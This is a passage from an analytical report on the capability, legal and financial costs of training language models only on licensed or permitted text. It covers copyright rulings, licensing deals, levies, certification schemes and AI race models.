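Buying licences would help with both the shortage of text and the gaps in subject matter, because publishers own the recent news and modern books that open corpora lack. But going from 2 trillion tokens to 10 trillion would take more than 300 times the 25 billion tokens that GPT-NL licensed, and those 25 billion raised GPT-NL's ceiling by only about 10%. A modest purchase therefore makes sense for filling gaps in subject matter, but it would do little about the shortage.

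Private user data would probably favour the leading developers. A company with a popular chatbot can train on conversations that its users have agreed to share, while a newcomer has none. There seems to be no public estimate of how much such data improves a language model. This advantage is mostly separate from web scraping, except that many of the companies with many users attracted them with models trained on scraped web data.

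Post-training should narrow the gap in some subjects. Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that kind of training. Much of this progress comes from practice on problems with checkable answers, which a permission-only developer can also use. Leading companies already pay for much of their post-training material. The Epoch AI newsletter puts OpenAI and Anthropic's data-related spending, which includes practice environments for reinforcement learning, in the billions of dollars. A permission-only developer could also buy such material without copying web pages.

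The same newsletter argues that better data, much of it written by other models, may account for most of the progress in software. A developer whose rule excludes text from models trained on scraped pages would miss part of that progress. If its software improved threefold a year while the leaders' improved tenfold, it would fall nearly four months further behind every year, in addition to any lag caused by the ceiling. Whether the rule allows AI-written text could then matter as much as how many books the developer licenses.

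### Which abilities would suffer most

The delay differs greatly between abilities. The crude extrapolation that gave a factor of 2 for the Comma models' average gave about 90 for HellaSwag. At a *g* of 50, those factors correspond to delays of two months and fourteen months. There is no sign that the kind of text causes a delay in programming, and almost no sign that it does for school science questions.

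The formula for repeated text doesn't measure this, because Muennighoff and colleagues tested their models on the same sort of web text they had trained them on. It describes how much rereading patents teaches a model about patents, not about everyday life.

The other weak point of a permission-only model is facts that appear in only a few places. Larger models retain more of these facts, so tests on small models will understate the loss.

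The gap would be widest in smaller languages. Langlais and colleagues count about 12 billion tokens of Polish in Common Corpus. Under the repeated-data formula, those tokens can never be worth more than 200 billion fresh ones, however many times they are repeated. A model can carry over reasoning and general knowledge from English, so its Polish would be better than that figure suggests, but it can't learn from English how people in Poland talk to one another or what they have been arguing about recently.

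## What does the law require, and what would permission cost in money?

A developer that wants text in everyday Polish could copy it from Polish forums and news sites without asking anyone. EU law allows this unless the owner has opted out, and most US rulings so far have been more permissive. Training only on text used with permission is therefore stricter than the law requires. A developer that does so must give up or pay for text that its competitors can lawfully use for free.

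| Text | EU law, commercial developer | US law, on the rulings so far | Permission-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog whose owner has said nothing | Allowed | Probably allowed | Excluded |
| News site that refuses AI crawlers | Excluded | Undecided, but a refusal alone doesn't settle it | Excluded without a contract |
| Printed book that the developer buys and scans | Allowed unless the owner has reserved the right | Allowed by one court | Excluded without a contract |
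| Book from a pirate site | Excluded | Judges disagree | Excluded |
| Article under CC BY | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

### The EU opt-out

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone, including a company developing AI, copy works to analyse them automatically. The developer must have lawful access to the work, which rules out pirate sites, and the owner must not have expressly reserved the right. For anything published online, the owner has to make that reservation in a form software can read, such as a robots.txt file. Article 3 makes a separate exception for research organisations, libraries and museums, and owners can't opt out of that one.

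Some authors' groups argue that lawmakers never meant Article 4 to cover chatbots, which weren't in wide use when they wrote it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 weakens that argument. It requires developers of general-purpose models to find and obey reservations made under Article 4, which would be odd if the exception didn't apply to training.

In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters. The court held that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics, and that the exception covers copying for analysis but not lyrics stored in a model's parameters. A developer who obeys every opt-out could therefore still infringe copyright if its model reproduces its training text, so the Apertus team had a legal reason to limit such reproduction.

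A month later, a Hamburg appeal court ruled on a case involving a photo agency whose website terms prohibited automated copying. The court found that these terms weren't machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when the copying took place, so an owner can refuse in plain words without reserving the right. Article 4 also doesn't specify what happens when an owner refuses after a developer has copied the page. The Apertus team deleted such pages, which may be more than the law requires.

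### Fair use in the United States

The US has no statute on AI training. Developers rely on fair use, a general defence that judges apply case by case. The Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2026, updated 17 November) sets out the four factors judges weigh: the purpose of the use, the nature of the copied work, the amount copied, and the effect on the work's market. The defence is stronger if the use is "transformative", meaning that the copier does something new with the work instead of replacing it.

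The briefing cites a count of more than 150 copyright suits against AI companies in the US. Three cases have produced the most important rulings so far.

| | *Bartz v. Anthropic* | *Kadrey v. Meta* | *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling | June 2025, trial court | June 2025, trial court | September 2026, appeals court |
| System | Claude, a chatbot | Llama, a language model | A legal search tool that wrote no text |
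| Purpose | Favours developer | Favours developer | Favours owner |
| Nature of the work | Favours owner | Favours owner | Slightly favours developer |
| Amount copied | Favours developer | Favours developer | Favours owner |
| Effect on the market | Favours developer | Favours developer, for lack of evidence | Favours owner |
| Result | Training fair, keeping a pirated library not | Training and downloading fair | Not fair |

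Anthropic bought some of its books in print and scanned them, and downloaded others from pirate sites. The judge in *Bartz* held that scanning the print copies and training on the books were both fair use, but that keeping the pirated copies in a permanent library was not. On this reasoning, a developer that buys a copy of a novel can train on it even if the novelist objects.

Meta had also downloaded pirated books, but a different judge in the same California district excused the downloads because they served a transformative purpose. He was more concerned that a model that writes thousands of cheap romances could hurt romance novelists' sales without copying a sentence from any of them, and he thought this kind of harm might decide other cases against developers. Meta won partly because the authors suing it had gathered too little evidence. The judge in *Bartz* rejected outright the idea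 that this kind of harm counts, while the US Copyright Office has accepted that it may.

*Ross* is the first appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Ross Intelligence, a startup whose software answered legal questions with passages from court opinions, asked Thomson Reuters for a licence to train on Westlaw, its legal database. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) says that Thomson Reuters refused, and that Ross then bought about 25,000 memos written by another company to use as training material. Many of the memos were based on Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries that its editors write for each opinion.

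Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, upheld the trial court's finding that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes. Ross had priced and advertised its product as a rival to Westlaw, and some law firms had switched to it. Ross could have written its own questions from the roughly ten million uncopyrighted court opinions it had. The consultant Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, quotes the court's answer to the argument that using the headnotes was quicker: "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

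A chatbot developer could distinguish its case from Ross's fairly easily. Ross's tool generated no text, so the Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to have limited importance for generative AI. The ruling also binds only the federal courts in a few eastern states and the Virgin Islands, and the big suits against OpenAI and Anthropic are in New York and California. Rights holders are more hopeful about the ruling. Madigan (2026) gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents them, in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect parties in pending AI suits to test the reasoning almost immediately.

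### Do lost licence fees count as harm?

The disagreement between judges that matters most for permission is whether a court should count lost licensing fees as harm to the market. If a developer copies a newspaper archive without paying, for example, the publisher loses the fee it might have charged.

Counting lost training fees as market harm risks circular reasoning. An owner can always say it would have charged for the copying, but it can only charge if the law requires a licence, which is what the court is trying to decide. Both California judges refused to count the fees for this reason. The trial judge in *Ross* did count them. Sookman (2025), in *ai training copyright infringement and fair use thomson reuters v ross*, quotes him calling "data to train legal AIs" an obvious potential market for the headnotes. According to Brinsa, the appeals court found market harm because Ross was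 building a substitute for Westlaw, a reason that doesn't depend on anyone selling training data.

If higher courts adopt the trial judge's view, each new licensing contract will weaken the fair use defence, because it is evidence that a licensing market exists. Developers who sign deals with publishers would then make it more likely that the law requires them to sign more. If higher courts side with the California judges instead, the deals will not have this effect.

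### Where the US government stands

The Trump administration sides with developers. In its legislative framework of March 2026, the administration said it believes training on copyrighted material is lawful, but that the courts should settle the question and Congress shouldn't interfere. In September the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI in the New York litigation. Brinsa reports in *AI Copyright Is Three Problems and Your Contract Covers One* (2026) that the publishers asked the court to give the brief no weight, and that OpenAI, Microsoft and the *New York Times* have all asked the judge to decide fair use before trial.

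The administration doesn't oppose licensing itself. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) reports that the administration suggested in its March framework that Congress consider letting rights holders negotiate collectively without antitrust liability. Publishers who agree on a joint price could otherwise be prosecuted as a cartel. In its brief, the Justice Department also expects the market for "specialized access to real-time, pay-walled, proprietary" content to continue whatever the courts decide.

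Members of Congress have introduced bills that would make developers liable for training on some or all copyrighted works, and others that would only make them disclose what they used. None has become law. The Congressional Research Service lists legislation and waiting for the courts as options, without recommending any of the bills, and notes that scholars disagree about whether developers could practically find and pay the owners of so much text.

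### The Anthropic settlement

The only large payment that a court has approved is the $1.5 billion settlement over the pirated library in *Bartz*. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave it final approval on 20 July 2026. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that it covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each. The $3,000 is before the authors' legal fees, which also come out of the $1.5 billion. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) adds that the judge rejected objections that the sum was too small.

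The $3,000 a book that Anthropic agreed to pay didn't buy a licence, although people often treat it as the going rate. It settled claims over past acquisition and copying, and left claims about Claude's output open. The sum also reflects the damages Anthropic risked at trial, which US law normally sets at no less than $750 for each infringed work and up to $150,000 if the infringement is wilful. Under the same judge's ruling, a developer who had bought the books second-hand would have owed the authors nothing.

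### What sellers charge

Voluntary contracts are better evidence of a price. Few sellers publish their terms, but the press has reported figures for some of the larger deals. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the figures for News Corp, its parent company, and for the *New York Times*.

| Seller | Buyer | Date | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarperCollins | Microsoft | November 2024 | $5,000 a book for three years, half of it for the author |
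| News Corp | OpenAI | May 2024 | More than $250 million over five years, partly in credits |
| *New York Times* | Amazon | 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year |
| Reddit | Google | February 2024 | About $60 million a year |
| *Financial Times* | OpenAI | April 2024 | Undisclosed |

Most of these prices cover more than training. The *Financial Times* deal, for example, also lets ChatGPT show summaries and quotations with links to the newspaper. A buyer may be paying mainly for current news, for reliable access to pages behind a paywall, or to avoid a lawsuit. The HarperCollins price is the best guide of the five to the price of training rights because it's per book and mostly concerns training.

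As with record labels, a contract with the seller doesn't always mean the writers agreed. HarperCollins asked its authors individually and left out those who declined. Reddit sold access to its users' posts under terms of service that most users had probably never read.

Buyers negotiated these prices while believing they could lawfully train on much of the same material for free. If courts or legislators required permission, owners would have more bargaining power and might charge more. But many more owners would also be selling, and a developer doesn't need any particular gardening book if a hundred others are for sale. Prices could therefore end up higher or lower than they are today.

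### The price of a library and twenty newspapers

Suppose a developer wants 500,000 modern books and the archives of 20 large news publishers for three years. At HarperCollins's price, the books cost $2.5 billion. If each news publisher charges $25 million a year, about what Amazon pays the *New York Times*, the archives cost another $1.5 billion. The total is $4 billion, or $1.33 billion a year.

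Press reports put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at about $13 billion, so the bill would have been roughly a tenth of it. That would be a serious but not prohibitive expense for a company that size, and its share of revenue would shrink as revenue grew.

GPT-NL received €13.5 million (about $15 million) in public funding for the whole project, including computing and staff. The library and newspapers would cost more than 250 times as much. At $5,000 per book, the entire budget would have licensed about 3,000 books. A 100,000-word book is about 130,000 tokens, so they would have supplied about 0.4 billion tokens. The project licensed about 25 billion tokens because it agreed to share revenue instead of paying in advance.

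Obeying the law alone would cost far less, at least in the US. If buying and scanning a used book costs $20, the same 500,000 books would cost $10 million under the rule in *Bartz*. Getting permission would cost 250 times as much, and most of the difference would go to authors and publishers.

The $4 billion wouldn't solve the shortage of text either. The books come to 65 billion tokens. If each news archive holds 5 million articles of 800 tokens, the newspapers add 80 billion. Together they would increase Common Corpus by about 7% and raise its compute ceiling by about 15%. The most favourable estimate of the delay assumes 10 trillion tokens, which is 8 trillion more than Common Corpus has. Buying those 8 trillion at the same average price would cost about $220 billion. Ordinary web pages should be much cheaper than books, so the true cost is probably far lower, but nobody has bought enough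 of them to establish a price.

A sensible buyer would therefore use licences to fill the gaps in open corpora and get its bulk from free sources.

### Paying people to write it all again

In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025), Kandpal and Raffel, two members of the Common Pile team, estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 language models from scratch. Even assuming deliberately low wages, they found that the text would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model.

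A simple calculation shows why the figure is so large. Fifteen trillion tokens are about 11.5 trillion words. At 1,000 words an hour, writing them would take 11.5 billion hours, and at $4 an hour the wages would total $46 billion. These inputs are illustrative, and novelists and scientists write more slowly and expect higher pay.

Kandpal and Raffel use their estimate to argue that developers owe much more to the people who wrote the text. The estimate is better understood as a measure of how much labour developers get free. It would far overstate licence fees, because the text already exists. A newspaper that paid its reporters years ago can sell the same archive to ten developers, and it gains from any fee above the cost of making the sale. A blogger who wrote for pleasure might ask for no fee, or might refuse at any price.

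### What money can't buy

Some copyright owners can't be found. The Anthropic settlement gives an unusually good measure of this, because the lawyers had a list of the books, a court-supervised campaign to reach the owners and about $3,000 to offer for each title. Owners claimed 91% of the books, which left over 43,000 unclaimed. The books in the settlement were also among the easiest works to trace, since it covered only those with a standard publishing number and a timely US copyright registration. The owners of forum posts written under pseudonyms would be much harder to trace.

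Other owners are easy to find, but the payment would be too small to justify the work of arranging it. A blog of 100,000 words contains as much text as a book, but few developers would offer $5,000 for it. A $30 payment would be less than the cost of an hour spent finding the blogger, explaining the contract and sending the money. At an hour each, arranging payment for a million blogs would take more than 500 people a full year. Standard online contracts could greatly reduce that time, but only for bloggers who respond.

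Some owners refuse to license their work. Thomson Reuters had good commercial reasons not to help a startup that wanted to replace Westlaw, and Universal and Sony are still suing Suno instead of licensing to it. Refusals are most likely where the AI product competes with the owner's business, so a developer may be unable to buy the best source on a subject. Writers who object to AI on principle won't sell either.

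Checking a seller's rights costs money too. Ross paid for its training memos and still infringed, because the company that wrote them had no right to the headnotes. A developer that buys from a data broker can run into the same problem. Even an honest publisher may not hold the AI rights to an old book, since contracts from the 1980s don't mention them. A magazine may contain photographs and syndicated columns that belong to other people.

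Collective licensing removes some of these costs. A society that represents thousands of authors can sign one contract and divide the money, as music societies do for radio play. It can act only for its members, though, and most people who write on the web don't belong to one. Some European countries let such a society also license the work of non-members unless they object. This would give developers much more text, but some of it would come from authors who neither agreed nor objected. A developer that uses only work with permission would have to leave that text out.

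### How GPT-NL pays its suppliers

Under GPT-NL's contract, the organisations that supplied text share half of the net licence revenue, which is what customers pay to use the model minus the project's costs. Publishers don't need to estimate the value of their archives beforehand, and the developer doesn't have to pay for the text before it has a product.

The contributors bear the risk instead. Suppose GPT-NL earned €10 million a year in net licence revenue, which would be a lot for a model whose first customers were five public bodies. Contributors would get €5 million, or €200 per million tokens if it were spread evenly over 25 billion licensed tokens. That is 26 cents for a 1,000-word article. HarperCollins's price works out at about $13,000 per million tokens a year, more than fifty times as much.

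Dutch publishers probably had reasons to join other than the 26 cents an article. They may want a domestic alternative to American models, or a precedent that AI developers should ask and pay. They might be less generous to a commercial startup. The definition of "net" also matters a great deal, because a project with many users could spend so much on computing that it has little or nothing to share.

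### A levy in place of the right to refuse

Under a levy, companies that deploy AI commercially would pay a compulsory charge, probably a percentage of revenue, into a fund for rights holders. In exchange, developers could train on published work without asking permission, and rights holders could no longer refuse. Legal scholars such as Martin Senftleben have proposed versions of this for Europe. Open Future's version would also support public broadcasters, libraries and open projects such as Wikipedia. In December 2025, an Indian government committee proposed a compulsory licence for AI training, with royalties tied to the revenue of the AI systems.

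A levy would remove nearly all the capability cost for developers. A startup with no revenue would owe nothing, while a large company would pay a lot. The levy could also pay people nobody would ever negotiate with, though if the fund couldn't identify the author of a forum post, it would have to spend that author's share on a collective purpose.

Rights holders who responded to the US Copyright Office's inquiry into AI objected that compulsory licensing would take away control over their work, and denied that the voluntary market had failed badly enough to justify it. The Office's 2025 report also expressed practical and moral reservations about compulsory licences, and recommended letting voluntary licensing develop without government intervention for now.

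Publishers have financial reasons to object as well. A 5% levy on $13 billion of revenue would raise $650 million a year. Divided evenly over 15 trillion training tokens, that would pay less than $6 a year for a full-length book, compared with about $1,700 a year under the HarperCollins deal. A real fund would collect from more companies and could give books extra weight, but a committee would decide how much. Publishers that can already sell their archives would also lose most of their bargaining power, because buyers could train on the text anyway. They would have something to sell only if developers needed fast or continuing access to paywalled pages.

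A levy is therefore a better deal for a blogger than for News Corp. Under most US rulings so far the blogger gets nothing, and in the EU she can refuse but has little chance of being paid. The hardest objection to answer comes from authors who don't want the money. An illustrator who thinks image generators will destroy her profession gains little from a small annual payment for helping to train one. Legislators could meet this objection by keeping the opt-out alongside the levy, but developers would then pay for the right to train and still lose the work of everyone who refused.

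## What happens to a developer that adopts the rule alone?

A levy would apply to every developer in a country, but a developer that chooses alone to train only with permission gets a later or weaker model while its rivals keep using the web. When customers leave, it has less money for chips, staff and licences for its next model. It also loses influence over how other companies behave, which may have been one of its reasons for adopting the rule.

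Most research on this problem concerns safety precautions, which can also slow a developer down. The results apply only partly to a rule requiring permission for training data, because safety precautions can prevent a disaster that would hurt rivals too.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

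A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely, at an expected cost of ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

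*s* = µ/(*en*),

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With µ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%.

More enmity always raises the risk, more teams usually do, and more information can. With two teams, µ = 2 and *e* = 1, there is no risk if the teams know nothing about capabilities, a 33% risk if each knows only its own, and a 42% risk if each knows both. In this last case the more capable team wins, and its safety level is its lead divided by *e*, so it can be more careful when its lead is larger.

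These results are mathematical and not based on data. The model describes a race with one finish line, and it leaves out customers, courts and prizes for second place. It also leaves out consent, so within the model a permission rule would only lower a team's capability.

### When companies can afford to be responsible

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but avoid a race to the bottom on safety because regulators, courts and customers make unsafe products expensive for them. It argues that these pressures are weaker in AI, where buyers can't easily judge a product's safety and much of the harm falls on other people.

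They then ask when two companies would both choose the responsible course. A company that expects its rival to cooperate with probability *p* should cooperate if

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*,

where *a* is its payoff if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if only the rival cooperates, and *d* if neither does. Cooperation becomes more likely as *p*, *a* and *b* rise and as *c* and *d* fall.

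In an invented example, a company gets a payoff of 10 if it and its rival both cooperate, 4 if only it cooperates, 9 if only its rival does, and 6 if neither does. The company should then cooperate if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is above two thirds. If taking advantage of a cooperative rival paid 12 instead of 9, the company should not cooperate, however likely its rival was to do so.

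A permission rule does badly on most of these quantities. Developers can't easily trust each other to follow it because they can't inspect each other's training data. More importantly, developers do fine when none of them adopts the rule, because they share the market as before and the loss falls on authors. Askell and colleagues call a shortfall in safety a collective action problem only if the companies themselves would also prefer a safer outcome. Developers have less reason to want everyone to train with permission, unless lawsuits make training without it expensive.

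More optimistically, the paper also points out that being first isn't always an advantage, because later companies can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. How much a delay hurts a developer therefore depends on the market.

### Why rivals wouldn't slow down too

In some newer models, competitors restrain themselves without an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-seeking firms whose AI becomes dangerous when it gets too far ahead of safety research. A disaster would end both firms' profits. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, the leader pauses to let safety research catch up in the only equilibrium of the kind Fudenberg and Koh mainly study. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible.

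Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress for a while, because a firm that stops holding back can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Training data is even easier to hide than progress, and a developer may never have to reveal it.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies three labs that divide their computing between research and customers. If one lab cuts research from 50% of its computing to almost nothing, the other two cut theirs to 35%. They slow down partly because they have less to fear from that lab and partly because they still want to avoid a catastrophe.

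In both models, firms have a selfish reason to care about the danger. But a developer that gives up scraped text doesn't make its rivals any safer, so they gain customers and have no reason to follow. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a closer parallel, in which a country's position is its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that slows down alone therefore worsens its position whatever its rival does.

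The effect of adopting the rule alone also depends on how much a developer loses by falling behind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) assigns a payoff of 1 to a country that wins safely and 1 − *W* to one that loses safely, so second place is worth nothing if *W* is 1 and almost as much as first if *W* is close to 0. For a company selling AI to businesses, *W* is probably somewhere in between, since customers use several suppliers and can switch.

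### Two developers and one careful rule

A small example shows when adopting the rule alone would pay. Two developers with equally good models split a market evenly. One adopts permission-only training and falls *d* months behind. Customers who care only about quality then divide between them according to the formula that Gan uses for a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, which gives the careful developer a share of

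1/(1 + e<sup>κ*d*</sup>).

The constant κ measures how strongly customers react to a lead, since each month of lead multiplies the leader's odds by e<sup>κ</sup>.

The careful developer has two possible gains. A fraction *q* of the market, such as hospitals or ministries, buys only from it because they want clean provenance. It also saves on lawsuits. Let *L* be that saving minus the cost of licences, as a share of the whole market's revenue. Without the rule it would earn half the market, so the rule pays if

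*q* + (1 − *q*)/(1 + e<sup>κ*d*</sup>) + *L* > 1/2.

Solving for *d* gives the delay at which adoption stops paying:

*d*\* = (1/κ) ln[(1/2 + *L*)/(1/2 − *q* − *L*)].

The table assumes that *L* is 2%. Gan chose the middle value of κ so that the model's labs would devote half their computing to research. That value doesn't come from sales data, and the other two are illustrative.

| Market | κ | Break-even delay if 5% insist on clean data | Break-even delay if 20% do |
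|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | 0.025 | 7.6 months | 25 months |
| Intermediate | 0.075 | 2.5 months | 8 months |
| Winner takes most | 0.5 | 12 days | 5 weeks |

The middle estimate of the delay for a well-funded developer is seven months. With that delay, and with 5% of customers insisting on clean data, a developer that adopts the rule alone would keep about 50% of the market's revenue in the divided market, 42% in the intermediate market and 10% in the market where the winner takes most. If the delay kept growing by five months a year, the rule would stop paying within two months even in the divided market.

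A legal saving of 2% of the market, after paying for licences, is a generous assumption. In a market worth $50 billion a year, that is $1 billion a year. The library and newspapers priced earlier would cost $1.33 billion a year, so the developer would have to avoid $2.33 billion a year in legal costs. Anthropic's settlement was a single payment over pirated copies, and a developer can avoid using pirated copies without asking authors for permission. If licences instead cost more than they save, by 2% of the market, the break-even delay falls from 2.5 months to little more than a week in the intermediate market where 5% of customers insist on clean data.

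The example also assumes that the loyal customers stay however far the model falls behind, and it leaves out the effect of lost revenue on the next model. Both simplifications favour the careful developer.

A startup with 2% of the market, by contrast, would more than double its income if it won all of the 5% that insist on clean data, even if it lost everyone else. To profit from this, it would also need to keep its licence costs low. If the example is roughly right, permission-only training should appeal much more to newcomers and specialists than to market leaders.

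### Who holds a certificate

The companies that have sought certification fit that prediction. Fairly Trained, the non-profit that certified KL3M, launched its scheme in January 2024. Its *Licensed Model Certification* requires all training data to be under contract, openly licensed, in the public domain worldwide or owned by the developer. The same requirements apply to any outside model the developer builds on or uses to write synthetic data. Most of MixtureVitae's AI-written exercises would therefore fail, and so would CommonCanvas, because its captions came from a model trained on web images.

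A developer that relies on fair use can't qualify for Fairly Trained's certification, because Fairly Trained treats that as a sign that the copyright owners haven't consented. A licence from a record label or stock library counts as consent, even if some of the artists would have refused. The developer must also check its suppliers' rights and keep records of what it used in each training run.

Nine companies held Fairly Trained certificates at the launch, and *Announcing our newly certified models (including LLM & speech) and new supporters* announced five more in March 2024. Of the 13 holders listed in December 2025, 11 make music or soundscapes, one sells voice-changing software, and one is listed for KL3M, the only language model. Bria was among the first holders, according to Scientific American's *This Computer Scientist Seeks a Future Where AI Development Values Copyright*, but was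 no longer listed. Holders have to renew every year, so a missing name doesn't mean the company failed the test.

At the launch, VentureBeat reported the organisation's claim that many consumers and companies would prefer developers who get consent. The number of certificates hardly supports this. The market for generative AI grew enormously in those two years, but the list of holders stopped growing after the first few months. Cost can't be the reason, since a company with revenue above $10 million pays a $500 submission fee and $6,000 a year. The list does understate how many companies train with permission. Moonvalley, for example, wasn't listed, though it sells its video generator as trained on licensed footage. But if a certificate brought in many customers, such companies would have good reason to get one.

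### Microsoft's "clean" model

Microsoft evidently thinks some business customers care where training data comes from. In June 2026 it introduced MAI-Thinking-1, a language model for reasoning tasks. Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026) records an onstage claim that the model had a "clean and commercially licenced data lineage". The technology news site The Stack listed lower exposure to copyright settlements as one of the model's selling points.

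Willison (2026) first wondered whether a Microsoft model could be the first generally useful coding model built without unlicensed web text, then read the technical paper and concluded that it wasn't, because the training data included a crawl of the public web. ComplexDiscovery's *Microsoft's first reasoning model arrives with a provenance pitch* (2026) puts the crawl at about 794 billion pages after filtering. The Decoder's *Microsoft trained its MAI models on unlicensed web data* concluded that Microsoft does what every other AI company does but markets its data as especially clean.

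At the launch, Microsoft denied relying on "unlicensed or opaque data". In Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026), as updated in August, the denial covers only "opaque data", and Microsoft calls its datasets "clean, traceable, and enterprise-grade".

Microsoft AI's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) lists Common Crawl, public code from GitHub, pages collected by the company's Bing crawler and some licensed text. Microsoft says it left out paywalled pages and sites that had opted out, which puts the model on the fourth rung of the ladder, with Apertus. Microsoft reports that the model matches Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. A developer can evidently honour opt-outs and still build a strong coding model, although no version trained on unfiltered data exists for comparison.

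A developer that really does train with permission is at a disadvantage if a rival can call scraped data "clean". Buyers can't tell the two apart without reading technical papers, and they won't pay extra for a difference they can't see. An independent certificate would solve this problem if buyers asked for it.

No developer of a leading general-purpose language model is known to have adopted a permission-only rule. The nearest case is in music, where Suno switched to licensed recordings after settling a lawsuit. The switch resulted more from legal pressure of the kind Askell and colleagues describe than from a voluntary decision to accept a disadvantage.

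### Indemnities as a substitute for clean data

A business worried about copyright can instead ask for an indemnity, a seller's promise to pay if someone sues the customer over the product. Adobe offered one for Firefly in 2023. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI made similar promises the same year for products built on scraped data, and Anthropic followed. The terms vary, and most exclude customers who infringe on purpose.

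An indemnity removes much of the legal reason for choosing a permission-only model. It also favours large companies, because its value depends on the seller's ability to pay. A startup whose model is trained on fully licensed data may therefore offer a cautious buyer less protection than Microsoft does with one trained on a web crawl.

That leaves buyers for whom compensation isn't enough. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, points to law firms whose clients forbid tools trained on unlicensed material, and to specialists who sort documents for trials and may have to explain their software to a court. It reports that companies buying AI now routinely ask about training data and indemnities, and advises them to ask whether an indemnity still applies after they customise the model. It gives no figures for how often the source of the training data decides a purchase.

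Public bodies, such as GPT-NL's first customers, could be another such group. Their spending may be enough to support a specialised model that also has public funding, but it is far too little to pay for a leading one.

### Does consent make AI safer?

A developer that respects authors won't necessarily build safer AI. One argument for a link is that a developer that needs permission has to know what is in its data. Microsoft AI writes that a company that can't account for what shaped a model can't fully understand its behaviour. That is plausible, but Microsoft was selling a model at the time, and the data it described came largely from the open web.

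Some evidence suggests that knowing a text's source helps developers keep junk out of training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) studies tools that feed junk to crawlers, including Nepenthes, which traps them in a maze of worthless pages. Common Crawl captured 53 pages from one such maze in 2025, one of which ended up in FineWeb. A larger share of deliberately faulty code got through: 93.6% passed the researchers' reproduction of the filters used for the coding model StarCoder2. They conclude that developers need to check either the content or its source. A permission-only developer would check the source anyway, but a licence doesn't guarantee quality, since anyone can publish broken code under the MIT licence.

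Disclosing training data is also different from having permission to use it. The developers of OLMo and Apertus publish web text that most of its authors never licensed. Data contracts often require secrecy, and Microsoft AI won't name its private data suppliers because the agreements are confidential. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, covers how they acquired their data and which opt-outs their crawlers obey. A developer could fully disclose both while training on scraped pages.

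The other argument in favour is that a company in the habit of keeping good records and turning down useful data on principle may be more willing to delay an unsafe model. No study seems to have tested whether the two kinds of restraint go together.

However, a permission rule can use up a lead that the developer might have used to work more safely. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, *e* is 1, and the more careful team leads by 0.5. That team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. If a data rule lowers its capability by 0.2, its lead shrinks to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70%. If the rule lowers its capability by 0.5, the teams are level and the model predicts certain disaster.

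A still larger handicap would reduce the risk again, because the rival would then have a comfortable lead and could be careful without falling behind. In this model, the risk is highest when the handicap makes the race close. This conclusion assumes that a leader uses its lead to improve safety.

Gan's model suggests the opposite, because it counts every lab as a source of danger, including those that finish second. Its baseline assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe when three labs race. If one lab cuts research to 10% of its computing, it falls about ten months behind, and the risk drops to 68% because that lab has more time for safety research before it reaches each level of capability. A delay caused by a data rule might have a similar effect if the developer could still pay for safety research out of its reduced revenue.

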